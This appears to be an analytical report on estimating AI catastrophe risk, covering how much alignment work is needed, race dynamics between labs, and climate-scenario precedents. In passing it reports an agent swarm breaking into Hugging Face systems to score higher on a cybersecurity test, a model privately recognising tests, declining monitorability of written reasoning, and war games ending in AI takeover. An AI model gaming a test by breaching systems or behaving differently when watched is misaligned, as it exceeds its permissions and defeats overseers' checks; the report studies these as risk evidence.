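Both sides are right, because "difficulty" covers two quantities. One is the amount of research and engineering needed to make a given kind of system safe to deploy. This is a fact, though nobody knows it. The other is the amount of work people actually do before they deploy the system, which is a choice. Alignment fails if they deploy it before doing enough.

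If the work needed to align a model varies with its design, the fact about difficulty is a list of how much work each design needs. Perhaps a model that reasons in readable text would need two years of work and a neuralese model six. The developer can choose a design but can't change how much work each one needs. Such a list is a small example of what the philosopher David Lewis called a dependency hypothesis.

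To keep the arithmetic simple, take one design and measure the work in years at a steady pace. Write W for the work needed and T for the time people spend on it before deployment. Then:

P(failure | T) = P(W > T)

Suppose a forecaster gives W the probabilities in the second column below. (All the numbers are invented.) The other columns show whether the work would be finished after three different lengths of time.

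| Work needed | Probability | 3 months bought | 3 years bought | 10 years bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 20% | Finished | Finished | Finished |
| 3 months to 3 years | 30% | Unfinished | Finished | Finished |
| 3 to 10 years | 30% | Unfinished | Unfinished | Finished |
| Longer, or no amount is enough | 20% | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished |
| Probability of failure | | 80% | 50% | 20% |

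Failure here means deploying an unfinished system, which might not always end in catastrophe. If half of these failures ended in catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe would be 40%, 25% or 10%.

The second column is the same whatever people decide, while the bottom row depends on how long they take. If the chances of three months, three years and ten years are 60%, 30% and 10%, the overall probability of failure is:

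0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

That 65% depends partly on how long developers are expected to take, even though it looks like a technical judgement. Somebody with the same technical beliefs who was sure that developers would take ten years would say 20%.

In the last row of possibilities, even ten years is not enough to solve alignment. Kokotajlo's group designed its plan to allow for this, so participants can keep extending the pause if nobody has solved the problem. The world would then go without superintelligence for longer, perhaps permanently.

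### How much work a year buys

Time is an imperfect measure of work, because a year of research can achieve a lot or very little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he thinks today's models are an almost endless source of insight. He believes a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it gave developers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time to work on alignment.

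A reply to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* questions whether progress on alignment needs stronger models. It notes that almost no effort, relatively speaking, has gone into theoretical alignment work. If a pause showed that researchers did need better models, the pause could end and development could resume slowly.

Extra money and staff help only if people can divide up the work. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* raises the question of whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step has to wait for the one before. If it does, a billion AI researchers would be little better than a few, but their speed would still help. At a hundred times human speed, ten years of thinking would take about five weeks and thirty years less than four months, though experiments and human checks would take longer. The AI researchers would also have to be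 trustworthy, and making them trustworthy is part of the alignment work.

A rule's official length can also differ from the delay it causes. In his November essay, Amodei suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which Lifland thinks would cause a delay of about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. Postponing the main training run of a new model by six weeks would cause a delay of only two or three days, because other research would continue.

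We can apply these delays to the invented example, starting from three months. If the 30% in the second row is spread evenly over the 33 months it covers, each extra month lowers the probability of failure by about 0.9 points. A two-month delay lowers it from 80% to 78%, an extra year to 69% and an extra two years to 58%.

If Amodei expects that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, he probably thinks it more likely than this that the work is nearly within reach. Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Their disagreement over policy is therefore partly about W.

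T is a choice, but a single body cannot always make it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same pressure between companies.

### What recent evidence shows

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could have done catastrophic damage. The incident shows that alignment work was unfinished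 in mid-2026, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the rest would take one year or twenty.

Written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what models are doing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites the system card, Anthropic's report of its test results, for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will lose some of the safety advantage that Kokotajlo sees in chains of thought, and his easier route to alignment may take more work than it seemed to.

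Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might make up for the loss. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. A closer reconstruction implies that the description contains more information about the activity. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The result is progress in interpretability, but it also makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

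In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks and now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate misbehaviour in present models. A team might change course for that reason alone, so the shift isn't clear evidence that complete understanding is a long way off and that W is therefore large.

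Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. If they are right, some of the work will be easier than many people feared. Researchers would still have to get from understanding neurons to predicting what a whole model will do in untested situations.

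### Why good results change so little

Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. If so, good test results before then are likely in every scenario, which makes them weak evidence of which scenario is true.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing its safety tests if the work needed is under three months, and chances of 80%, 70% and 60% in the other three cases. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% and adding the products gives a 75% overall chance of a pass. If the model passes, dividing each product by that total gives new probabilities for the four cases of 24%, 32%, 28% and 16%. The same calculation for a failed test gives 8%, 24%, 36% and 32%.

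| Time bought | Probability of failure before the tests | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% | 76% | 92% |
| 3 years | 50% | 44% | 68% |
| 10 years | 20% | 16% | 32% |

Failing the tests raises each figure by 12 to 18 points, while passing them lowers it by only four to six. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind makes a similar point about interpretability. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as optimistic that it can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

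### Paying for information

How much anyone knows about W, the work needed for alignment, depends on how much effort they put into finding out. In 2023, Anthropic made it a top priority to learn which scenario it was in, and Lindsey's team has since chosen to look for different information. A test can change what people do next without changing how much work is needed.

In the invented example, ten years of work still leaves a 20% chance of failure. Suppose the developer then runs a test that catches unfinished work three times out of four, and deploys only if the system passes. The probability of failure falls to a quarter of 20%, or 5%. (A test that sometimes rejected finished work would also cause needless delay.) This calculation depends on the developer not deploying a system that fails the test.

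A review of Kokotajlo's proposal, *Plan A by AI 2040*, recommends changing the pace of AI development as evidence about alignment difficulty improves. Better tests of that difficulty would make forecasts more accurate, but they wouldn't make anyone safer if nobody would slow down in response to the results.

Some information mainly describes the work AI companies do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to measure how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. These measures would help a government judge how fast and how carefully a company is moving, but they would help less in judging how much care is enough.

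Learning about W may require stronger models. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many of its most serious concerns might arise only in systems near human level, and it admitted that studying such systems could speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. According to the reply about pausing, the knowledge may not be worth the danger, because the only extra evidence from building stronger systems is whether we are still alive. That goes too far, since researchers learned something from the Claude Opus 4.6 audit without anyone being killed. But building a stronger model to study it is fairly safe if little work remains and dangerous if a lot does, and the developer has to decide whether to build it before knowing how much work remains.

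## How should an estimate treat a race between developers?

Developers' speed affects how much safety work people finish before deploying a very capable AI, and each developer's speed depends partly on the others'. Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer or state to move faster and spend less on safety because others may do the same.

A race is hard to classify as either a choice or a state of nature, because it consists entirely of people's decisions but nobody chooses the race. Each company sets its own speed, but one that slows down while its rivals don't will fall behind. The companies could end the race together if each trusted the others to stop.

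For a single company, most of the uncertainty about the race is strategic, meaning it is about what another decision-maker will do when that may depend on what the company does. Unlike a fixed but unknown fact, a rival's pace may change when the rival sees what the company has done or guesses what it is about to do.

### Three estimates for one careful lab

In an invented example, two labs can each be careful or fast, and the probability of catastrophe depends on both.

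| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 5% | 15% |
| Lab is fast | 15% | 25% |

Each lab adds 10 percentage points of risk by going fast, whatever the other lab does. Suppose each would accept up to 12 points of extra risk to get ahead, or to avoid falling behind. Then the labs face a prisoner's dilemma in which both go fast, neither gets ahead, and the risk is 25% instead of 5%.

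Now suppose one lab decides to be careful anyway and wants to state the risk that remains. It could give three different answers.

| How the lab treats its rival | Chance the rival is fast | Risk if the lab is careful |
|---|---|---|
| As a fixed uncertainty | 80% | 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13% |
| As someone who responds | 40% | 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 5% = 9% |
| As a party to a binding agreement | 0% | 5% |

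The 13% figure assumes that the lab's conduct doesn't affect its rival's. That is reasonable if the rival can't see what the lab is doing, or is really racing someone else. Under that assumption, a fast lab would face a 23% risk, so being careful lowers the risk by ten percentage points.

The 9% figure assumes that the rival is 80% likely to go fast if the lab does, but only 40% likely if the lab is careful. Under that assumption, being careful lowers the risk by 14 percentage points. The lab has to be sure, though, that its own care would make the rival more likely to be careful. Careful labs could tend to have careful rivals only because both have seen the same alarming test results.

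The 5% figure assumes an agreement that neither lab can make alone, so the lab should publish it with the words "given a binding agreement". If there were a 10% chance that the rival would cheat, the risk under the agreement would rise to 6%. If the lab also thought such an agreement only 25% likely, and expected a 9% risk without one, its overall estimate would be about 8.3%.

### How competition lowers safety

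The lab still needs some basis for its 80% and 40%. Models of races are attempts to work out what developers will do from their circumstances. An early paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

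A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. Skill ranges up to μ, so a higher μ means skill matters more compared with cutting corners. Total safety lowers a team's score by one point, which is a small handicap if μ is 10 but a large one if μ is 0.5.

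Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one team lowers its safety slightly, by an amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally safe rival win. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now has a more dangerous AI, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium, when no team can gain by changing its safety level, the gain and the cost are equal:

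s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take every precaution. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own skill, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

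| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Their own skill only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

In this model, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to have a chance of winning, and a leader that knows its nearest rival is close behind does the same to stay in front. Extra teams usually increase the risk too, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk is then 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

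In the model, safety results from competition, so a forecaster who accepted it would need to estimate how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety, how much enmity there is between teams, how many teams are racing, and what they know about each other's capabilities and their own. Armstrong and colleagues think technology largely determines the first of these. People can change the others, for example by building trust or merging teams. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities, halving enmity cuts the modeled risk from 60% to 20%. However, no team halves enmity alone, and the teams in the model can't respond to one another once the race has begun.

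### When rivals can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping capability level with safety.

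What the firms do depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be how strongly a firm's profits rise with its own capability, and β how strongly they fall with its rival's. Then:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint is not.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.
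- If λ is anywhere between, both are equilibria.

One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the two limits at 0.5 and 1. With λ between them, at 0.9, both firms would do better if both paced themselves. But a leader facing a rival that always races earns slightly more by racing from the start (0.3448) than by slowing down until the rival catches up (0.3396). Each firm therefore races or paces itself depending on which it expects the other to do.

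In this middle range, two forecasters could agree on every technical fact and on what each firm wants, yet disagree about whether there will be a race because they disagree about what the firms expect of each other. Public statements might change those expectations. Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run rival AI developers, voiced support. But a firm that intended to race could easily make such a statement too.

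Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out. Firms in their model can respond to what they learn, so the prospect of being caught deters cheating. The earlier result that knowledge is dangerous doesn't contradict this, because it comes from a model in which each team chooses its safety level once and can't punish anybody.

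*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one lab can reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. It models three labs during the period when AI speeds up AI research, with each lab deciding how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. When all three race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule chosen to serve the labs' joint interest lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the probability to 6%. If one lab adopts the same slow pace alone, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on this research from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls only to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves.

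The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose the racing speed he had assumed. The model therefore can't show that real labs will race this hard. It is more useful for comparing restraint by one lab with restraint by all of them. A lab that holds back alone achieves 28% to 30% of the reduction that the labs achieve by holding back together, and this share changes little when the restraint is milder.

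Other models differ on whether fear of catastrophe would slow anyone down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be, because it would hit winner and loser alike and so doesn't affect the choice between deploying first and letting the other side do so. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In that model, a country that wins by racing has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while one that wins without racing is certain to avoid it.

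Suppose two evenly matched countries have both paused, and each values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W and a catastrophe at 0. Continuing to pause is worth 1 − W/2 to each. Racing would be worth only 0.85 even if it guaranteed victory, so neither country gains by breaking the pause if W is below 0.3. The disagreement is partly about whether one side's restraint makes the world safer or merely lets the other side cause the same disaster. In the two-lab example, restraint does make the world safer, because one lab's care lowers the risk by ten percentage points even when its rival is fast.

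*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race to AGI is not a prisoner's dilemma, that supporters of racing overestimate its benefits, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a lab that assumes a fixed 80% chance that a rival will go fast is ignoring part of the harm it does by going fast itself.

Experimental evidence on races between developers is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The data did not support the predicted difference between these groups. Opponents' actions and fear of falling behind helped to explain unsafe choices. That fits the idea that labs respond to one another,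 but each participant's risk was private, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when a catastrophe would hit everyone. The participants also had much less at stake than the head of an AI company does.

### A precedent from bioterrorism

Risk analysts have already argued about how to treat other people's decisions. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. The assessment divided possible attacks into steps, and experts gave a probability for each one, including the terrorists' choice of target and pathogen. DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method.

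The National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical mistakes and needless complexity in the DHS assessment and questioned how it modelled terrorists. In a draft that DHS quoted, the committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and colleagues, all members of the committee, complained that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or reactor failures.

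They gave the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an analogy. Experts using the DHS method would have assigned small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to it choosing planes as weapons, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because an unlikely event can happen even when the forecast was right. Their better argument is that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, see defences and plan around them, so a probability estimated before a country strengthens one target may be wrong afterwards.

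DHS (2008) replied that its intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. It also objected that the committee's proposed alternatives assumed attackers know which plan would do the most damage, which even the US government, with its sophisticated models, couldn't always predict. An analyst would need to know what terrorists believed would happen, and DHS said such data did not exist. DHS later promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations.

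Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, respond to a claim that probabilities of attack are no different in principle from probabilities of natural disasters. They describe an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. He avoids the two that the defender thinks most likely, because the defender will be ready for them, and the two it thinks least likely, because they would probably fail. He picks the one in the middle, so the ranking turns out to be wrong because he read it. Another attacker might choose whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, and then even a random ranking would prove correct.

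Keeping the forecast secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because the forecast can still fail if it leaves out what an attacker might learn. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender expects B and can save 900,000 lives by concentrating on it, or 800,000 by dividing its defences. But the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and will switch to A if it wouldn't. Concentrating on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the defences saves 576,000.

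Unlike terrorists, AI developers don't want a catastrophe. They can also talk to one another and sign agreements. But like terrorists, they respond to what they see and expect, so the criticism applies to any estimate that uses the same probability of a fast rival for every policy. Publishing a forecast could even make it come true. If a government announced that a foreign rival was 90% likely to race, its own companies might speed up, and the rival might then race in response.

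### Modelling the rival's decision

Adversarial risk analysis, a method developed by David Rios Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks, offers a way to meet both sides' objections. (Banks was on the committee that criticised DHS.) The analyst writes down the opponent's decision as the opponent would see it, and puts probabilities on whatever she doesn't know about his aims and beliefs. She then works out his best response to each of her own options in every case. The share of cases in which he chooses an action becomes her probability for that action. With C for catastrophe, d for her decision and a for his action, she adds up over all his possible actions:

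P(C | d) = sum of P(C | d, a) × P(a | d)

Suppose the careful lab in the earlier example can imagine ten equally likely versions of its rival.

| Version of the rival | How many of ten | If the lab is careful | If the lab is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined to win | 4 | Fast | Fast |
| Afraid of falling behind | 4 | Careful | Fast |
| Unwilling to take the risk | 2 | Careful | Careful |
| Chance the rival is fast | | 40% | 80% |

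These are the probabilities behind the 9% estimate. The table also shows how a lab could arrive at 13% by mistake. If the lab had only seen its rival while the lab itself was racing, it might mistake four frightened rivals for determined ones and conclude that the rival was 80% likely to go fast in any circumstances.

The method doesn't remove the difficulty that DHS raised. Somebody still has to decide that four versions in ten are frightened, and there may be little evidence for that number. The rival may also be modelling the lab's model of the rival, and the analyst has to stop adding layers at some point. Still, the probability now changes with the lab's decision, and a critic can dispute the specific assumption behind that change. The rival's response also depends on seeing the lab's restraint, so a lab that keeps its restraint secret should expect it to have less effect on the rival.

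### Whose choices *AI 2040* takes for granted

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, is instead "a recommendation, not a prediction", according to its announcement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals "still have to behave in believable ways". In this report's terms, the scenario is a prediction of other countries' decisions, conditional on America's.

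The scenario therefore has to give China reasons to agree. According to Astral Codex Ten, China shares many American worries about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Each country would place its AI chips in data centres that the other could inspect. The scenario estimates that 98.5% of existing chips would be found and assumes that China might use the rest to cheat.

This is a sensible rule for a plan addressed to the American government, which needs to know what would happen if it took the advice and can't make China act reasonably. The rule is also fair in that a Chinese planner could use it the other way round. But the two estimates would have different conditions. In the two-lab example, each side could follow its own plan, give its rival a 40% chance of going fast and report a risk of 9%. If both followed their plans, the risk would be 5%, but the average of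 the two reports would still be 9%.

The rule is harder to defend when it treats "America" as one decision-maker until 2040, because that includes presidents and Congresses not yet elected. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described war games that started from a version of Plan A without full openness about research. Roughly twice, a new administration removed the limits and misaligned AI took over. A war game shows what its players find plausible, so it is weaker evidence than history, but these players evidently did not think American restraint would last by itself.

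The scenario promises that American leaders will be wise, but China's leaders would have no such assurance, and they would also ask whether the next president might abandon the deal. The plan partly allows for this by relying on inspection instead of trust. It would also let each side destroy the data centres built after the deal if the deal broke down. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement raises the possibility that the US government might take over the AI companies. The scenario leaves this out, although the public anger about AI it describes makes a takeover easy to imagine.

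Even if an estimate assumes good choices, the results may still be bad. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything in the scenario is a prediction except its key recommendations. He thinks that if the plan fails once in force, the most likely reason is that regulators approved dangerous AI because they mistakenly believed it was safe. American regulators could make that mistake while following the plan faithfully.

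He also now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. He thinks China would be more likely to take the talks seriously if America had already made a sacrifice, though China might catch up slightly in the meantime. If he is right, China's probability of agreeing depends on what America does, just as the rival's chance of going fast depends on the lab in the 9% estimate, so a prediction of China's behaviour should take American conduct into account.

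### How controllable the race looked in late 2026

Kokotajlo said in July 2026 that any major deal with China seemed unlikely, and his group put the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for AI to stay under human control.

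The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. Even a signed version would have covered only the use of AI in war, leaving both countries free to develop it as fast as they liked.

American companies have made a little more progress, at least in writing. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, each lab therefore has as much to gain from going faster as it did before, though the audits could reduce the risk by improving safety work.

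The talks and the accord are reasons to give a binding agreement some probability, since the people who would have to make one are meeting and say they want restraint. That doesn't justify using the 5% estimate as a forecast. Even without a treaty, an incident channel might help lower the chance of a fast rival if it let each side see that the other was being careful. But a frightened rival would need evidence that the other side will accept a slower pace, and neither government has yet provided it.

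## Should human choices be given probabilities at all?

A lab that gives an agreement between AI developers a 25% chance is putting a probability on a human choice. Climate assessors have mostly refused to do this for agreements on emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, estimates how much the world will warm if people emit a given amount of greenhouse gas, but it has mostly declined to say how likely people are to emit that amount. Researchers have argued about this since 2001.

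### Warming given emissions

In the IPCC's method, modellers first write several emissions scenarios, each of which combines a consistent story about population, economic growth and technology with a path of emissions. Climate scientists then estimate how much the planet would warm under each scenario, and how sure they are. In 2007, for example, the IPCC judged that the world would warm by 1.1°C to 2.9°C over the century under the lowest of six scenarios, and by 2.4°C to 6.4°C under the highest. It gave each range a probability of more than 66% but did not assign probabilities to the scenarios themselves.

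These are conditional estimates, and without probabilities for the scenarios nobody can average them into an all-things-considered one.

The six scenarios came from the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000). Its modelling teams produced 40 scenarios from four storylines, none of which assumed any new climate policy. They stated that the scenarios "are not assigned probabilities of occurrence". The IPCC warned users against building a central "best-estimate" scenario from the set, and against treating the share of scenarios with a given outcome as the probability of that outcome. If ten of the 40 scenarios had high emissions, that would not make high emissions 25% likely.

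In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC accepted subjective probabilities for how the climate would respond, even though nobody can repeat the experiment on the real Earth. So its refusal had to do with predicting what people would do, not with subjective probabilities as such.

### The dispute over the missing probabilities

Using these scenarios, the IPCC reported in 2001 that the world would warm by between 1.4°C and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100. The top of its previous range was 3.5°C. The IPCC (2007) acknowledged that some routes to high emissions, such as fast growth in both population and income per head, appear less likely than others. The 2001 range did not indicate this. John Reilly and colleagues calculated a 90% range of 1.1°C to 4.5°C, and another team, which treated the scenarios as equally likely, got 1.7°C to 4.9°C.

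The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued that if experts gave no probabilities, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Barrie Pittock and two colleagues also argued for giving probabilities in *Probabilities will help us plan for climate change* (2001). According to Ho, Budescu and colleagues in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019), Schneider compared the IPCC's omission of probabilities to warning policymakers that a meteorite could destroy the Earth without saying how likely it was. In The New Republic's *TNR Q&A*, he added that a probability can be subjective and still be an expert's judgement.

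Users behaved much as Schneider had feared. According to *Global-Change Scenarios* (2007), a review for the US Climate Change Science Program, most later analyses used only two or three of the 40 scenarios. Some researchers assumed the probabilities they needed, for instance by counting scenarios. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, planners in coastal Louisiana relied on a single scenario in which the sea kept rising at its existing rate, although the IPCC had projected that the global rate might increase two- to fourfold.

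Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, wanted researchers to study all the possible outcomes instead of guessing which was likeliest. They held that the probability of a social choice is unlike the probability of a physical quantity. The climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide already has a value, which better measurements can narrow down, but emissions in 2100 depend on decisions that people have not yet made, and many of those people have not been born.

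Social factors also depend on one another. *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios* (Schenk and Lensink, 2007) gives an example from Grubler and Nakicenovic, who say that zero economic growth can't sensibly be combined with rapid technological change. An analyst who draws each factor separately at random will therefore produce many futures that make no sense.

None of this rules out giving human choices probabilities. A bettor can assign a probability to an election result before anyone votes, and an analyst can model the links between factors. *Global-Change Scenarios* points out that demographers routinely project population probabilistically, though it also depends on human decisions. An analyst who knows less can give a wider range, but it may be too wide to be useful.

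A harder problem is that complicated scenarios have vague boundaries, and any exact story about the next century has almost no chance of coming true in every detail. According to the IPCC's account of the dispute, Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, answer that a scenario can stand for a cluster of similar futures, and people can judge one cluster more likely than another. *Global-Change Scenarios* finds the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario gives one number, such as emissions in 2100, and weakest when it tells a detailed story. By that standard, "the ten largest developers spend under 5% of their computing power on safety" can have a probability, but "a world of responsible AI" probably can't until someone defines it.

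### Targets and other people's decisions

Some scenarios are goals. In a method called backcasting, an analyst might start from a world with very low emissions in 2100 and work backwards to find out what people would have to do to get there. Robinson (2006), an energy and climate researcher who commented on a draft of *Global-Change Scenarios*, argued that this method assesses whether a future is feasible, which is different from whether it is likely. The authors replied that they could not see the difference and that both words expressed a subjective probability. But they changed their text to say that probabilities are not appropriate for scenarios stipulated as goals or targets.

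That leaves room for probabilities on things that nobody plans, such as population growth or the cost of solar panels. It is a sensible compromise, but we can also assign probabilities to whether governments will adopt a target and whether they will hit it if they do. A government considering a rule that no company may train a model above a certain size needs to estimate how likely companies are to obey the rule, but not how likely it is to pass the rule itself.

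*Global-Change Scenarios* also separates the decisions of a scenario's users from everyone else's, much as Savage separates acts from states. Other people's decisions can have probabilities, while the users' own options stay outside the scenario. An engineer designing a sea wall should therefore include the chance that governments will cut emissions, but a government deciding whether to cut emissions should not assign a probability to its own choice.

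If the government ignores this rule, its reasoning can become circular. Suppose analysts leave out high-emissions scenarios because they expect strict climate policy. Officials then see modest warming in the remaining scenarios and conclude that strict policy is unnecessary, even though the modest warming depends on that policy. Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI already assumes that humanity will work to reduce the risk, so citing it as a reason not to make that effort would be the same mistake.

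The same official may need both treatments. Other countries' emissions are joint choices for a diplomat when she negotiates a global agreement, but uncertainties when she advises on a national law.

### Three attempts to supply the numbers

Ho and colleagues ran three studies in which experts estimated the probabilities of different levels of carbon dioxide emissions in 2100. The final analysis included 66 participants. The researchers divided the range of possible emissions into six intervals, which makes 15 pairs. For each pair, the expert moved a slider to show how much more likely one interval was than the other. The researchers calculated a probability distribution from these ratios and let the expert correct it. They avoided asking for each probability directly because people who answer that way often give figures that add up to more than 100%.

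The experts were asked to assume that climate policy would be "mild, at best". In the first group the median estimate was 54 billion tonnes a year, somewhat more than the world emits today. A second group estimated 71 billion on the same assumption and 57 billion under the Paris Agreement of 2015. The experts disagreed widely, and three expected people to remove more carbon dioxide than they emitted. But most of the experts clearly thought some levels of emissions more likely than others. Some people refused to take part because they objected to assigning probabilities to scenarios.

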